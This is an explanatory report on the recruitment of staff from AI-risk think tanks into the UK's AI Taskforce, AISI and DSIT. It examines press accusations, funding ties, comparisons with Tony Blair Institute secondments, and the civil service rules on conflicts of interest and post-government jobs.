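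Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved partly because he thought AI safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies to coordinate. He also thought that very few senior researchers were working close to policy, and that he could do more good there than on a company's safety team. Of the many people he asked for advice, all but one told him to go. He was also relieved to leave the companies, where safety research can speed up AI progress as well as make AI safer.

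He later wrote that he had expected to give up technical research to advise on policy, but had underestimated how much good research could happen outside AI companies. He enjoyed meetings in which machine learning researchers, lawyers and civil servants worked out together how the government should deal with AI. By the end he was spending about 80 per cent of his advisory time across most of AISI's research teams, up from about 20 per cent at the start. He also thought AISI had gradually won more freedom from government procedures by producing results.

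Hogarth thought recruitment had been easier than outsiders expected. In TIME's *Ian Hogarth*, he described a community of researchers who had been "waiting for an opportunity to do this kind of public service". If he was right, many early recruits had wanted to do this work before the job existed, which would help explain how the Taskforce hired so quickly.

Nitarshan Rajkumar also described his job in terms of public service when he left the civil service in August 2024, calling it "an honour and a privilege" (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). He counted two years in the civil service, including time at DSIT's predecessor, so he must have started well before April 2023, when Hogarth says Rajkumar paused his PhD to join DSIT. He may have worked part-time at first.

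Peter Wallich, AISI's former senior AI risk adviser, has the clearest policy background of the group and made the most detailed complaints. He told GovInsider that rigid promotion rules frustrated people and that slow, restrictive security clearance could keep experts who had not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions. He also thought that standardised interview panels and name-blind recruitment, in which assessors do not see applicants' names, made it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. More positively, he said demand was high for the AI training he and a colleague had developed, which had reached more than 400 civil servants.

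The complaint about name-blind recruitment is the most interesting of these for think tank staff. In a small field, assessors may recognise the names of the best applicants, and hiding names stops them using that knowledge. But it also makes it harder for officials to favour people they have met at workshops, which is the Civil Service Commission's worry about appointments made without a competition. Wallich was talking about technical specialists. The case for hiding names is stronger for policy staff, who are easier to assess on a written exercise.

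Most of these accounts also served to recruit people. AISI published Irving's first essay on its website, and he ended it by encouraging readers to apply. In the second, he was looking for his own successor. DSIT printed testimonials from former secondees in a brochure for future applicants, and one of them, who had worked on data protection policy, called the experience "professionally rewarding". The writers may be honest, but they are unlikely to dwell on bad management or work that had little effect.

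Wallich spoke after leaving, which makes his criticisms more useful, though he was still sympathetic to AISI's aims. Leung and Irving left highly paid jobs for lower pay, and people who do that generally believe strongly in the work. A junior think tank analyst would probably have given up much less pay, or even gained some, and might have moved for more ordinary reasons, such as a secure job or experience of government. Someone who left GovAI for DSIT, disliked it and went back six months later would have had little reason to write about it, especially if they wanted the department to keep taking their advice.

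## Press and campaign coverage of the hires

In 2023 journalists and campaigners accused the British government of letting a small network with ties to technology companies and effective altruism steer its AI policy. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good, and some of its funders support organisations that work on AI risk. The critics documented financial and personal ties, but they mostly named investors and computer scientists, not policy staff from CLTR or GovAI. By 2026 the press was paying more attention to people from the Tony Blair Institute and technology companies who were working in DSIT.

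### Politico and The Record

Laurie Clarke's 2023 Politico article, "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans", charged that people who fear an AI catastrophe, mockingly called "doomers", were influencing government policy. In Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, published that October, campaigners referred readers to Clarke's article for concerns about the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit partner of the Taskforce.

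Clarke's headline makes claims about both access and influence. Nobody disputes the access, because Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, publicly named several advisers and partner organisations from the field. Influence is much harder to establish, because that requires evidence that Sunak's government would otherwise have made different decisions.

In the run-up to the Bletchley summit, DSIT also closed the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body set up in 2018 to work on the responsible use of data and algorithms. According to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, the department made no public announcement and gave the eight members little notice.

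A former member of the CDEI's board, speaking anonymously, said the board and the Taskforce had different ideas of safety. The Taskforce was concentrating on generative AI and on longer-term national security problems it had not yet properly defined, while the CDEI had been looking at tools already in use. The Record gave predicting welfare fraud and analysing convictions for sexual crimes as examples of current uses in Britain. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and the board's interim chair, criticised Hogarth's warnings about AI with superhuman abilities on similar grounds. He said even people who accept the idea still have to work out what regulation it calls for now.

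Both critics had just lost their seats, but their criticism was reasonable. It was a little too sweeping in 2023, when Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang were seconded to the Taskforce to test AI's effects on society, and became more accurate in February 2025, when the government narrowed AISI's focus to security.

The Taskforce probably didn't cause the CDEI's decline. A former senior CDEI official told The Record that ministers had lost interest as the organisation went through four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state, and that the Office for AI had also struggled to get their attention. A board member complained that the government's AI white paper, published in March 2023, a month before the Taskforce was announced, had failed to promote the CDEI's standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms. DSIT replied that it had appointed the board for a fixed term and would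 now draw on a broader group of experts, including former members.

The change made advice less open. The board's members had come through the standard public appointments process, and the board kept minutes. The anonymous member said officials would instead contact individual experts from a pool when a project needed them. Outsiders can find out who sits on a board, but they would struggle to learn which pool expert had advised on which project. This objection applies to think tank advice regardless of the adviser's views on AI risk.

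### The four people The Citizens named

The Citizens, a non-profit that does journalism on democracy, data and disinformation, published the most detailed investigation of 2023. Its report covered four people connected with the Taskforce, and it summarised the findings in Byline Times. Two of the four had ties to Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker associated with effective altruism and funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

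| Person | Role in 2023 | Main ties that The Citizens documented |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Member of the advisory board | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; advised Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017; co-founded ARC |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board and the Prime Minister's joint representative for the summit | Co-founded Entrepreneur First, whose investors include two founders of DeepMind |
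| Yoshua Bengio | Member of the advisory board | Google gave his research institute, Mila, $10 million in three rounds from 2016; co-founded Element AI, which ServiceNow bought |
| David Krueger | Researcher for about six months | $2.34 million in grants from funders linked to effective altruism; helped Mila to win $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy |

Christiano's case is the strongest because his own organisation, ARC, became a partner of the body he was advising. Open Philanthropy had also disclosed a personal tie between Christiano and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was advising ARC by 2023. The Citizens produced no evidence that Christiano helped choose ARC, and the Taskforce had good reason to want it, since few organisations could do its kind of testing in 2023. But a government body that takes advice from a partner's founder should expect questions about how it chose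 that partner.

The case against Bengio is much weaker. ServiceNow, the software company that bought his start-up and kept him on as an adviser, works for several British public bodies. The Citizens also mentioned £9 million that the Crown Prosecution Service had put into a contract with DXC, a partner of ServiceNow, to run prosecutors' software. The report does not explain how a seat on an AI safety advisory board could have affected that contract.

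The Citizens listed five grants to Krueger, of which two, worth $1.25 million, came from Open Philanthropy. Byline Times turned this careful finding into a worse accusation, reporting that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million. Research grants usually pay for students, staff and computing, often through a university, so the phrase may mislead readers about his private interest. His short stay at the Taskforce also limited his influence on its later work.

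The Citizens called both Christiano and Krueger prominent figures in effective altruism. It could point to Christiano's public writing in support of the movement, but for Krueger it relied on the grants and on freelance mentoring for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to the movement. That is weaker evidence, because a researcher can take a funder's money without sharing its philosophy.

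The Citizens was worried about Clifford's ties to industry, not to effective altruism. He was on leave from Entrepreneur First, which invests in people starting technology companies, while he helped to organise a summit in which DeepMind had an obvious interest. The worry looks stronger now that he has joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests, though a job he took in 2026 is poor evidence of bias in 2023. Darling's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s sovereign AI* called for a broader reset of the government's relations with technology companies.

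DSIT did not respond to questions from Byline Times, including whether Christiano kept a financial interest in OpenAI and what the department's conflict of interest policy meant in practice. The only official answer was a general promise, made earlier in the Taskforce's first progress report, that all appointments would comply with that policy. DSIT missed an easy chance to explain which interests people had declared and which decisions they had stayed out of.

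None of the four was a policy analyst from a think tank. The Citizens wrote before the summit, probably too early to include Jade Leung, the GovAI co-founder whose hiring Hogarth announced on 30 October. It ended by asking why the Taskforce had not chosen experts with a different outlook on AI, a question that could fairly be asked about policy staff too. But its evidence does not show that CLTR or GovAI placed anyone in government.

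### Money, beliefs and decisions

*Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (spiked, 2023) took the charge much further, claiming that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It grouped effective altruism with six other schools of thought, including transhumanism, under a label coined by the philosopher Émile Torres and the researcher Timnit Gebru. It argued that these ideas had gained respectability through money from Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been convicted of fraud over his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The argument treats the people who received the money, the people who held the beliefs and the people who made policy as one group, but each needs separate evidence.

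Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* records a grant to CLTR of £4 million over three years, with an offer to match up to £3 million that CLTR raised elsewhere. If CLTR used the whole offer, it would have £10 million, 70 per cent of it from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy has also funded GovAI, the other main think tank, as well as Krueger's research and, in 2017, OpenAI.

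But the CLTR grant dates from August 2024, so it cannot explain how the government set up the Taskforce or whom it hired in 2023. CLTR had, however, received more than $2.8 million by June 2022, and Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended it to donors in August 2023. The 2024 grant was also for general support, so CLTR can decide how to spend it. Still, a funder that provides so much of a think tank's income can influence it without giving instructions, because the staff know they will need the grant renewed.

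Donors to CLTR were partly supporting its contact with government. CLTR has helped arrange placements for experts in government. These placements are the closest the funding evidence comes to the hires, and they deserve more attention than the critics gave them. Without the experts' names, however, it is impossible to tell whether any of them went to the Taskforce, AISI or DSIT, or whether they came from CLTR's own staff.

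Shared beliefs are the easiest part of the charge to establish, but also the least useful. Hogarth had warned about "God-like AI" in the Financial Times before ministers appointed him chair, so they knew his views. Many people with no obvious tie to effective altruism also feared advanced AI. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup*, a long New Statesman investigation, that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took his concerns to a Cabinet Office minister after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

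Dunn also gives the fullest press account of how Sunak came to care about AI safety, and the think tanks don't feature in it. Henry de Zoete, who arrived in Downing Street in 2022, told Simon Case, then the cabinet secretary, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their own models were doing. De Zoete arranged for the British government to get the same briefing. In early 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played Sunak a convincing fake of the Prime Minister's voice, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, briefed him on whether AI threatened human existence.

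If this account is right, company executives and a political adviser did more than any think tank to start the change in policy. The account is not conclusive, because Dunn relied on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews, and officials are more likely to remember meeting a famous executive than reading a memo from CLTR. Think tank papers may have mattered more once ministers had decided to act and officials needed proposals. Dunn's sources also described DSIT staff who spent months without offices or email addresses, and senior officials who left technical understanding to universities and other institutions. A small organisation with a well-written brief could have had a lot of influence in those conditions.

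The Citizens argued instead that the companies gained from talk of distant catastrophe, because it drew attention from the harm they were already causing and could help them shut out competitors. That may have been true of some. But a former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained that the focus on safety was putting people off AI. Meta, at least, evidently did not think the policy suited it.

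People concerned with extreme risks helped to shape the Taskforce's advisory board, partners and research, but later policy is the best evidence against the idea that one network controlled AI policy as a whole. In November 2024 Hassabis addressed Keir Starmer's cabinet, and Dunn reports that he now presented AI as a solution to the government's problems. Ministers responded with enthusiasm. The licensing rules that some think tank staff and their co-authors had proposed in 2023 were still not law at the end of 2024. In March 2026 Rachel Reeves, as Chancellor, said Britain should adopt AI faster than any other major economy. According to Dunn, several bodies were competing to run AI policy in 2023, and none had clear authority over it.

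### The Tony Blair Institute comparison

In March 2026, the openDemocracy investigation *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026) reported that the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) had placed staff in DSIT. TBI is a large think tank and consultancy, founded by the former Prime Minister, that argues for rapid adoption of AI in government. The investigation reported the same of the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation founded by Larry Ellison, and Faculty, a British AI company that had been one of the Taskforce's partners in 2023.

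Tom Westgarth, a senior policy adviser at TBI, spent 11 months at DSIT from November 2024, and TBI paid for the placement. On LinkedIn he wrote that he had advised on delivering the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main programme for expanding the use of AI. Shone described this as a key role in drafting the plan, which usually carries more influence than helping to deliver it. TBI said the secondment was public knowledge and that Westgarth had announced it at the time.

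Shone reported that TBI hired Laura Gilbert, who had led a technical AI team in government, and then seconded her straight back to her old job. He saw this as a possible way around the rules that stop former officials using their contacts to lobby. Gilbert said she had returned on secondment from the Ellison Institute for a short handover while her team moved into DSIT. After four months she left again to become TBI's head of AI. Accounts of her employer differed even though journalists had investigated the case closely, which is a good reason to be cautious about the looser claims in staff biographies.

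Faculty lent an employee to Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology secretary, during the 2024 election campaign. Labour valued this help, one day a week for two months, at £36,000, or roughly £600 an hour by Shone's estimate. In October 2024, after Kyle had become Secretary of State, Faculty seconded someone to DSIT for four months. The government declined to describe the work, and Faculty did not comment. Since Labour took office, Faculty has won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million. Both came from other departments, so neither is directly linked to the secondment.

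Emily Middleton's consultancy, Public Digital, had seconded her to Kyle before the election, and she had previously been on loan to Labour Together, a think tank close to the party's leadership. After Kyle took over DSIT, she became a senior civil servant there on a salary between £125,000 and £208,000, whereas Westgarth was not a government employee. Her appointment was probably among those that led the Civil Service Commission to review exceptions in August 2024.

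Jim Killock, who runs the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, said the government was asking staff from organisations with a stake in its technology policy to help write it. A spokesperson replied that the government made "no apologies for bringing cutting-edge expertise" from universities and industry into its work. They added that it supported the whole technology sector rather than individual companies, and that the usual propriety and ethics rules applied to all secondees. The reply was fuller than the one DSIT gave in 2023, but the spokesperson did not explain how officials decided which organisations could supply the expertise.

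Staff also moved from government to think tanks. DSIT (2026) disclosed that its head of AI incubation had left the civil service on 31 March 2026 and started as an engineer at TBI on 13 April. The department told him to stay out of commercial discussions that could involve his future employer while he was still an official.

Some objections to these arrangements apply to AI risk think tanks more strongly than others.

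| Objection | TBI, the Ellison Institute and Faculty | CLTR and GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| The lender or its main donor could profit | Strong: Faculty sells to government, and Ellison co-founded Oracle, which has business interests in British data | Weaker: neither sells AI products, though a major donor has funded an AI company |
| Staff may work on policies that their employer promotes | Applies: Westgarth worked on an AI programme that suited TBI's aims | Applies: GovAI offered to supply secondees for a reporting scheme proposed on its own blog |
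| Outsiders cannot see who did what | Partly applies: Westgarth announced his move, but Faculty's secondee remains unnamed | Applies at least as strongly: GovAI has not named its secondees to DSIT or AISI |
| People move between the lender and the department | Applies: Gilbert did so twice | Applies: Tommy Shaffer Shane went from DSIT to CLTR |

A New Statesman investigation found that Ellison's foundation had given or pledged TBI at least £257 million since 2021, more than 35 times the maximum CLTR could receive under Open Philanthropy's 2024 offer. TBI had grown to over 900 staff in at least 45 countries, while CLTR and GovAI, with a few dozen staff each, could not place people across Whitehall on a similar scale. Funding is an imperfect measure of influence, since one well-placed secondee in a small AI team might matter more than ten in a large department.

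The commercial objection is therefore much weaker for the AI risk think tanks. They often recommend rules that would cost AI companies money, which makes it hard to argue that they are acting for the industry. But a think tank that exists to reduce catastrophic risk has reason to want the government to take that risk seriously, and an official on loan from it may find that view natural, just as a secondee from TBI may find rapid adoption natural. Officials should check for both leanings, even when the think tank has no commercial interest.

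The AI risk think tanks look less open than the critics of 2026 might have expected. Shone could investigate Westgarth because Westgarth had listed his secondment on LinkedIn, but nobody could do the same for GovAI's unnamed secondees. The openDemocracy findings also show what a journalist can discover about a middle-ranking policy adviser. No comparable investigation has named someone from CLTR, which is mild evidence that few CLTR staff made such moves, though reporters had more obvious reasons to look at TBI.

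### Assessments of AISI in 2026

By 2026 AISI had many admirers, some with ties to GovAI. In July, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, described AISI as the anchor of Britain's role in international discussions of AI. They cited Anthropic's decision to give AISI, and no other body outside the United States, early access to its Mythos models. Luke Cavanaugh was then a summer fellow at GovAI, and Scott Singer worked at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The article listed both affiliations.

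Cavanaugh returned to the subject in November with Harry Camilleri, both writing in a personal capacity. They called AISI "highly effective" and credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, building testing tools that AI safety non-profits had adopted, bringing technical talent into government and inspiring similar bodies in 10 other countries. For each point they linked to a publication by the British government or the Civil Service Commission, which had helped to design AISI's hiring arrangements. Their judgement may well be right, but the links provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

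GovAI's links with AISI give it some interest in the institute's reputation, but that does not make Cavanaugh's praise insincere. His second article was critical in places. He and Camilleri warned about access to models and advised AISI against becoming a research funder. This advice conflicted with the grants programme for which AISI had brought in Shahar Avin, one of its few known recruits from a risk centre.

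Dunn is a more useful source because he was so hostile to the government's embrace of AI. He mentioned in passing that AISI was still regarded as a global leader, but did not say by whom. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) appeared in October in The House, a magazine about Parliament. Taylor wrote that AISI kept Britain in touch with American and Chinese AI development, and that it was on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Her headline asked whether it was still fit for purpose.

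Almost all of this praise is for testing models and recruiting engineers, and AISI could excel at both with or without policy staff from CLTR or GovAI. A defence of hiring from think tanks would need examples of good policy work by these recruits, and the favourable articles give none. Critics have likewise not identified a decision that one of these recruits made badly.

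## Judgments by Parliament and ministers, and the rules on conflicts of interest

A think tank analyst must declare any relevant outside ties before taking a post at DSIT, but the public will probably never see the declaration. MPs and peers questioned ministers and officials about conflicts of interest in 2023 and 2024, and nearly all their concerns were about investors and technology companies. No parliamentary committee, regulator or auditor appears to have examined staff from AI risk think tanks as a group.

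### What a new recruit has to declare

The UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*, updated in November 2024, sets minimum standards for applying the Civil Service Code to outside interests. It covers permanent and fixed-term staff of all grades. DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy must meet these standards. Before DSIT offers someone a job or agrees to a secondment, it must ask about relevant interests and decide how to handle them.

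Recruits have to declare interests including shares, paid outside work, voluntary roles and close relationships formed at work. They also have to declare previous jobs, especially during their first years as civil servants. An adviser who had just left CLTR would have to declare that job if it was relevant to the new one, and an unpaid affiliation with GovAI might also need declaring.

The guidance distinguishes between actual, potential and perceived conflicts. An actual conflict is a present risk to someone's judgement, and the department must remove it, for example by changing the person's duties or keeping them out of a decision. If GovAI bid for a DSIT research contract, a GovAI secondee could not help to choose the winner. A potential conflict is one that might arise later, and a perceived conflict is one that a reasonable outsider might suspect. In both cases the person can keep working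 on the matter with safeguards. A secondee advising on a licensing scheme that GovAI researchers had proposed would probably have a perceived conflict. The manager could tell everyone involved about the connection and have someone else check the advice.

The line manager usually decides how to handle a conflict of interest, and should ideally ask a second colleague to check the decision. Managers have to consider how they would defend the decision to a judge or the public. The process depends a lot on the manager, who in a small AI team may know the think tank and its staff well. Anyone who fails to declare a relevant interest can face disciplinary action.

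In an October letter to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Sarah Munby (2023), then DSIT's permanent secretary (its most senior official), repeated the Taskforce's promise that these rules would cover all its appointments. She later told MPs that DSIT had built a "conflicts capability", a dedicated team or process for the Taskforce's conflicts of interest. The checks varied from person to person because some had more exposure to policy than others. By that logic, policy staff should have had closer checks than engineers with no say over policy.

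### Which declarations the public can see

Publication depends mainly on seniority. The table shows the position for civil servants at DSIT.

| Civil servant | Interests published while in post | Who handles the next job | Published on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director general or above | Paid outside work, plus all relevant interests for members of the department's board | Civil Service Commission | The Commission's advice |
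| Deputy director or director | The same | DSIT | A summary of DSIT's advice |
| Policy adviser at a lower grade | None | DSIT | None |

Departments do not have to publish senior officials' voluntary roles or previous jobs, the interests most likely to link someone to a think tank. DSIT (2024) published a register of senior officials' paid outside work for the year to March 2024, giving each person's name, role and outside employer. Henry de Zoete kept his Oxford fellowship when he returned to DSIT in March 2026. The department would have had to list it only if he held a senior grade and the fellowship was paid.

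People whom ministers appoint directly to advisory roles have separate registers of interests, which DSIT (2024) began publishing as a collection in October 2024. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* gives the most detail about anyone connected with the Taskforce. Hogarth had investments in four companies directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three at their June 2023 value, so he could not profit from later rises, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest.

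DSIT added this declaration to its website 16 months after Hogarth's appointment. The entries for voluntary roles and previous employment both read "None declared", although he had long worked in technology. So even a full published declaration can reveal little about someone's professional background.

Matt Clifford's declaration became public through a freedom of information request. DSIT's *Response* (2024) says the department published it that day because of the wider public interest. DSIT had no count of the conflicts it had identified in his work on the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* later reported that his public register omitted several AI interests. DSIT said he had declared all relevant interests to the department, which suggests that a gap in a public register may be the department's choice.

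DSIT also withheld the names of officials below the senior civil service from the correspondence it released, treating them as personal data. It would probably withhold the names of GovAI's secondees too if someone requested them. A request for the number of secondees from each organisation would be more likely to succeed, unless the numbers were small enough to identify individuals.

### Leaving for a think tank

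The business appointment rules cover the jobs people take after leaving government. *Advising on exits* (Stuart, 2025) explains that they apply to civil servants at all levels. They are meant to protect the integrity of government when someone's next job might create a conflict of interest or appear to.

Until October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases. Ministers announced its closure in July 2025, after a review that asked public bodies to justify their separate existence. They moved its work on officials to the Civil Service Commission, which already regulated recruitment (Parallel Parliament, 2025). ACOBA closed on 13 October and referred former ministers to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (ACOBA, 2025).

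The Civil Service Commission takes applications under the Business Appointment Rules only from officials at director general level or above and from the most senior special advisers (*Update on interim arrangements for applications under the Business Appointment Rules*, 2025). One applicant was a former government chief digital officer who wanted a part-time job with an AI trade body (*Advisory Board Member, UKAI Trade Organisation Limited*, 2026). A mid-level adviser leaving AISI for CLTR would deal with their own department, and DSIT publishes advice only for senior civil servants and special advisers of equivalent rank.

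The rules also cover moves to non-profits. The government's 2025 summaries for DSIT include a deputy director who left for the charity One Small Thing. Another leaver had to avoid using privileged information and to check the rules before accepting any new job for two years. DSIT also set conditions when its head of AI incubation left for the Tony Blair Institute in 2026.

ACOBA's *Business appointment application* (2025) recommended much stricter terms for Rishi Sunak's role as a senior adviser to Anthropic. Until two years after he left office, he could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, advise the company on government contracts or initiate contact with the government on its behalf. The rules define lobbying as communicating with officials or ministers to influence a decision, policy, contract or grant in one's own interests or one's employer's.

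This definition could cover much of a think tank's work. CLTR exists partly to persuade the government to change its policies, so a former DSIT director with a two-year lobbying ban would struggle to do the job CLTR might have hired them for. DSIT could decide that a lighter condition was enough, since CLTR sells nothing to the government. It might also consider whether CLTR's policy advice served CLTR's interests or only the public's, a question that seldom arises with a company.

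The rules do not fit secondees well. Someone who returns to their old job at GovAI after six months at DSIT could be advising the same officials a week later. They would still have to keep government information confidential, but Munby referred to "appointments" in the promise and did not explain what would happen when a secondment ended.

### What ministers and officials told Parliament in 2023

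Peers raised the narrowness of the Taskforce's expertise before they raised conflicts of interest. At the Communications and Digital Committee's hearing on 12 September 2023 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023), Baroness Harding pointed out that Hogarth's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She also doubted that a team of AI researchers alone could develop good safeguards. Hogarth replied that the Taskforce was 11 weeks old, that he had started with urgent national security risks, and that the board included a GP.

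Hiring from CLTR or GovAI would have partly answered Harding's criticism, because their staff include specialists in law, policy and international relations. It would have done less to broaden the Taskforce's outlook, since both think tanks already shared its concern with extreme risks.

The Bishop of Leeds raised the subject again on 28 November, in the session published as the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, did not know whether the new institute employed ethicists. Sam Cannicott, a DSIT deputy director, said the institute would need to involve them. He also described Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director, as a member of the institute's board.

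At the same hearing, Lizzie Greenhalgh, another deputy director, said DSIT's Central AI Risk Function employed lawyers, economists, AI forecasters and people from regulators. This is one of the few official descriptions of an AI policy team outside AISI. She did not mention think tanks, though some of the forecasters could have come from them.

Emran Mian, the director general responsible for digital technology, told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023 that the government had been hiring experts from universities and industry (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He said officials had also relied on "quite a small set of organisations" for technical expertise before the Bletchley summit, some of them very small. He thought reporters had greatly exaggerated the split between groups worried about present harms and those worried about existential risk. Clifford denied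 that the government's approach amounted to regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to control the rules. He argued that the summit had placed extra scrutiny on seven very large companies and spared small ones.

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, gave the clearest defence of hiring people with conflicts of interest. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that people alleged everyone who truly understood frontier AI would fit into one train carriage (*Oral evidence*, 13 December 2023). She said experts were therefore "naturally going to have some conflicts of interest", and that people without any would know nothing about AI.

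Her argument, like DSIT's later case for AISI's class approvals, is stronger for engineers than for policy staff. DSIT could still have had good reason to hire someone from GovAI, who would have needed less time to learn the subject.

Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, asked Munby whether DSIT would publish the leadership team's outside interests. Munby said the department would not usually go beyond the normal arrangements, though it might give more details once Hogarth had sold his investments. Long Bailey replied that MPs would have to take Munby's word for it. Munby answered, "That is ultimately how the conflicts of interest process in Government usually works."

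Donelan also told the committee that DSIT had "brought some members of civil society into the Department", without naming them or giving their terms. She may have meant the two secondees from the Collective Intelligence Project. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, had asked how the department coped when the largest companies had far more people trying to influence it than it had to respond. Donelan presented the recruits as a balance to industry, treating their outside background as part of the solution to capture.

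Munby said about 120 people worked in teams devoted entirely to AI, out of a little over 2,000 in the department. She gave no breakdown by team or previous employer.

In May 2024 the Commons committee praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to let the institute keep hiring, Research Professional News reported. The committee was mainly worried that AISI could not get access to companies' future models.

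### The Lords report on capture and groupthink

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, contains Parliament's fullest treatment of these concerns. The committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". It said companies could gain influence by lobbying, or because officials without technical knowledge relied on a narrow pool of private sector experts.

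The committee thought that groupthink, which it defined as a dominant viewpoint that nobody systematically challenges, could cause similar problems. It noted concern that people focused narrowly on catastrophic risk, often the same people who had built the models, were dominating the safety debate. Its sources included the 2023 Politico article on "doomers". Neil Lawrence, who had chaired the disbanded data ethics board, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had also warned it about capture. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so it had a commercial reason to oppose strict rules.

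The committee recommended stronger safeguards at DSIT and the regulators for internal policy work, contact with industry and decisions to commission outside advice. Officials could have "red teams" look for weaknesses in their proposals, and could measure how new rules affected competition. When the committee asked Camrose what DSIT was doing about capture, he did not suggest that the department would strengthen its governance.

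The committee accepted that "some conflicts of interest are inevitable" and wanted the government to keep bringing in outside experts. It used Hogarth as its example. Members found no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and later changes in policy, and they praised him for accepting a financial loss to serve. But DSIT had set no deadline for confirming that he had dealt with his conflicts and had published too little about how he would do so. Munby had declined to release the statement she and Hogarth had signed, saying it was commercially sensitive.

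The committee proposed that the government publish the types of safeguard for people in high-profile AI roles and confirm within six months of each appointment that the safeguards were in place. Hogarth's declaration went online eight months after the report and well over six months after his appointment. It gave more detail than the committee had asked for, including the names of the companies.

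The government's response did not satisfy Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair. In a letter to Donelan on 2 May 2024, she warned about market concentration, limited competition and regulatory capture, according to WiredGov (2024). Computer Weekly reported that she criticised the government's lack of action to guard against capture in key public bodies.

### How far the concerns apply to non-profit staff

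The committee's proposals on conflicts would have had almost no effect on a typical think tank recruit, because they covered high-profile posts and the committee described a financial problem. A policy adviser from CLTR would probably have no shares in an AI company to sell, and a junior appointment would not lead to a public statement. Jade Leung's move from OpenAI was much closer to the committee's concerns.

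The passage on groupthink applies more directly, because several people from GovAI and CLTR could share a view of AI risk that their colleagues lacked the knowledge to question, even if none of them had a financial interest. The committee did not name either think tank, and blamed the narrow focus mainly on AI developers. But its recommendation on outside advice would have covered policy briefs from CLTR as well as those from companies.

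The rules on conflicts of interest are concerned with ties, so a belief that advanced AI is dangerous does not count as a conflict. Nor should it, because officials would then also have to declare a belief that AI is safe. A think tank recruit can have real ties, such as a former manager who wants the government to adopt a proposal, or a hope of returning to a job that depends on grants. A letter of appointment published by the UK government requires the appointee to withdraw from any matter in which they have a financial interest, but non-financial interests like these require withdrawal only where they might suggest a danger of bias.

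That test would have mattered for Shahar Avin, whose home university, Cambridge, could have applied to the AISI grants programme he helped to lead. The usual safeguard would be for him to take no part in decisions on Cambridge's applications, and the rules would not require AISI to publish such an arrangement.

Declarations are also less useful against groupthink because managers judge them one person at a time. If three former GovAI researchers joined the same DSIT team of eight, each could make an honest declaration, and their managers could reasonably decide that each old job posed no problem. The guidance does not require anyone to consider whether the three together have too much influence on the team's advice. A red team drawn from outside the field would be more likely to notice this, so the red team recommendation is more relevant to think tank hires than the six-month statement.

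No official body seems to have checked whether this has happened. The Civil Service Commission's audits of DSIT check whether it followed the recruitment rules, but don't analyse which organisations its recruits came from. The freedom of information reply about Clifford also covered Saul Klein, another investor. No minister appears to have told Parliament, in a written answer or at a hearing, how many people from AI risk think tanks have worked in the Taskforce, AISI or DSIT, or which organisations lent them.
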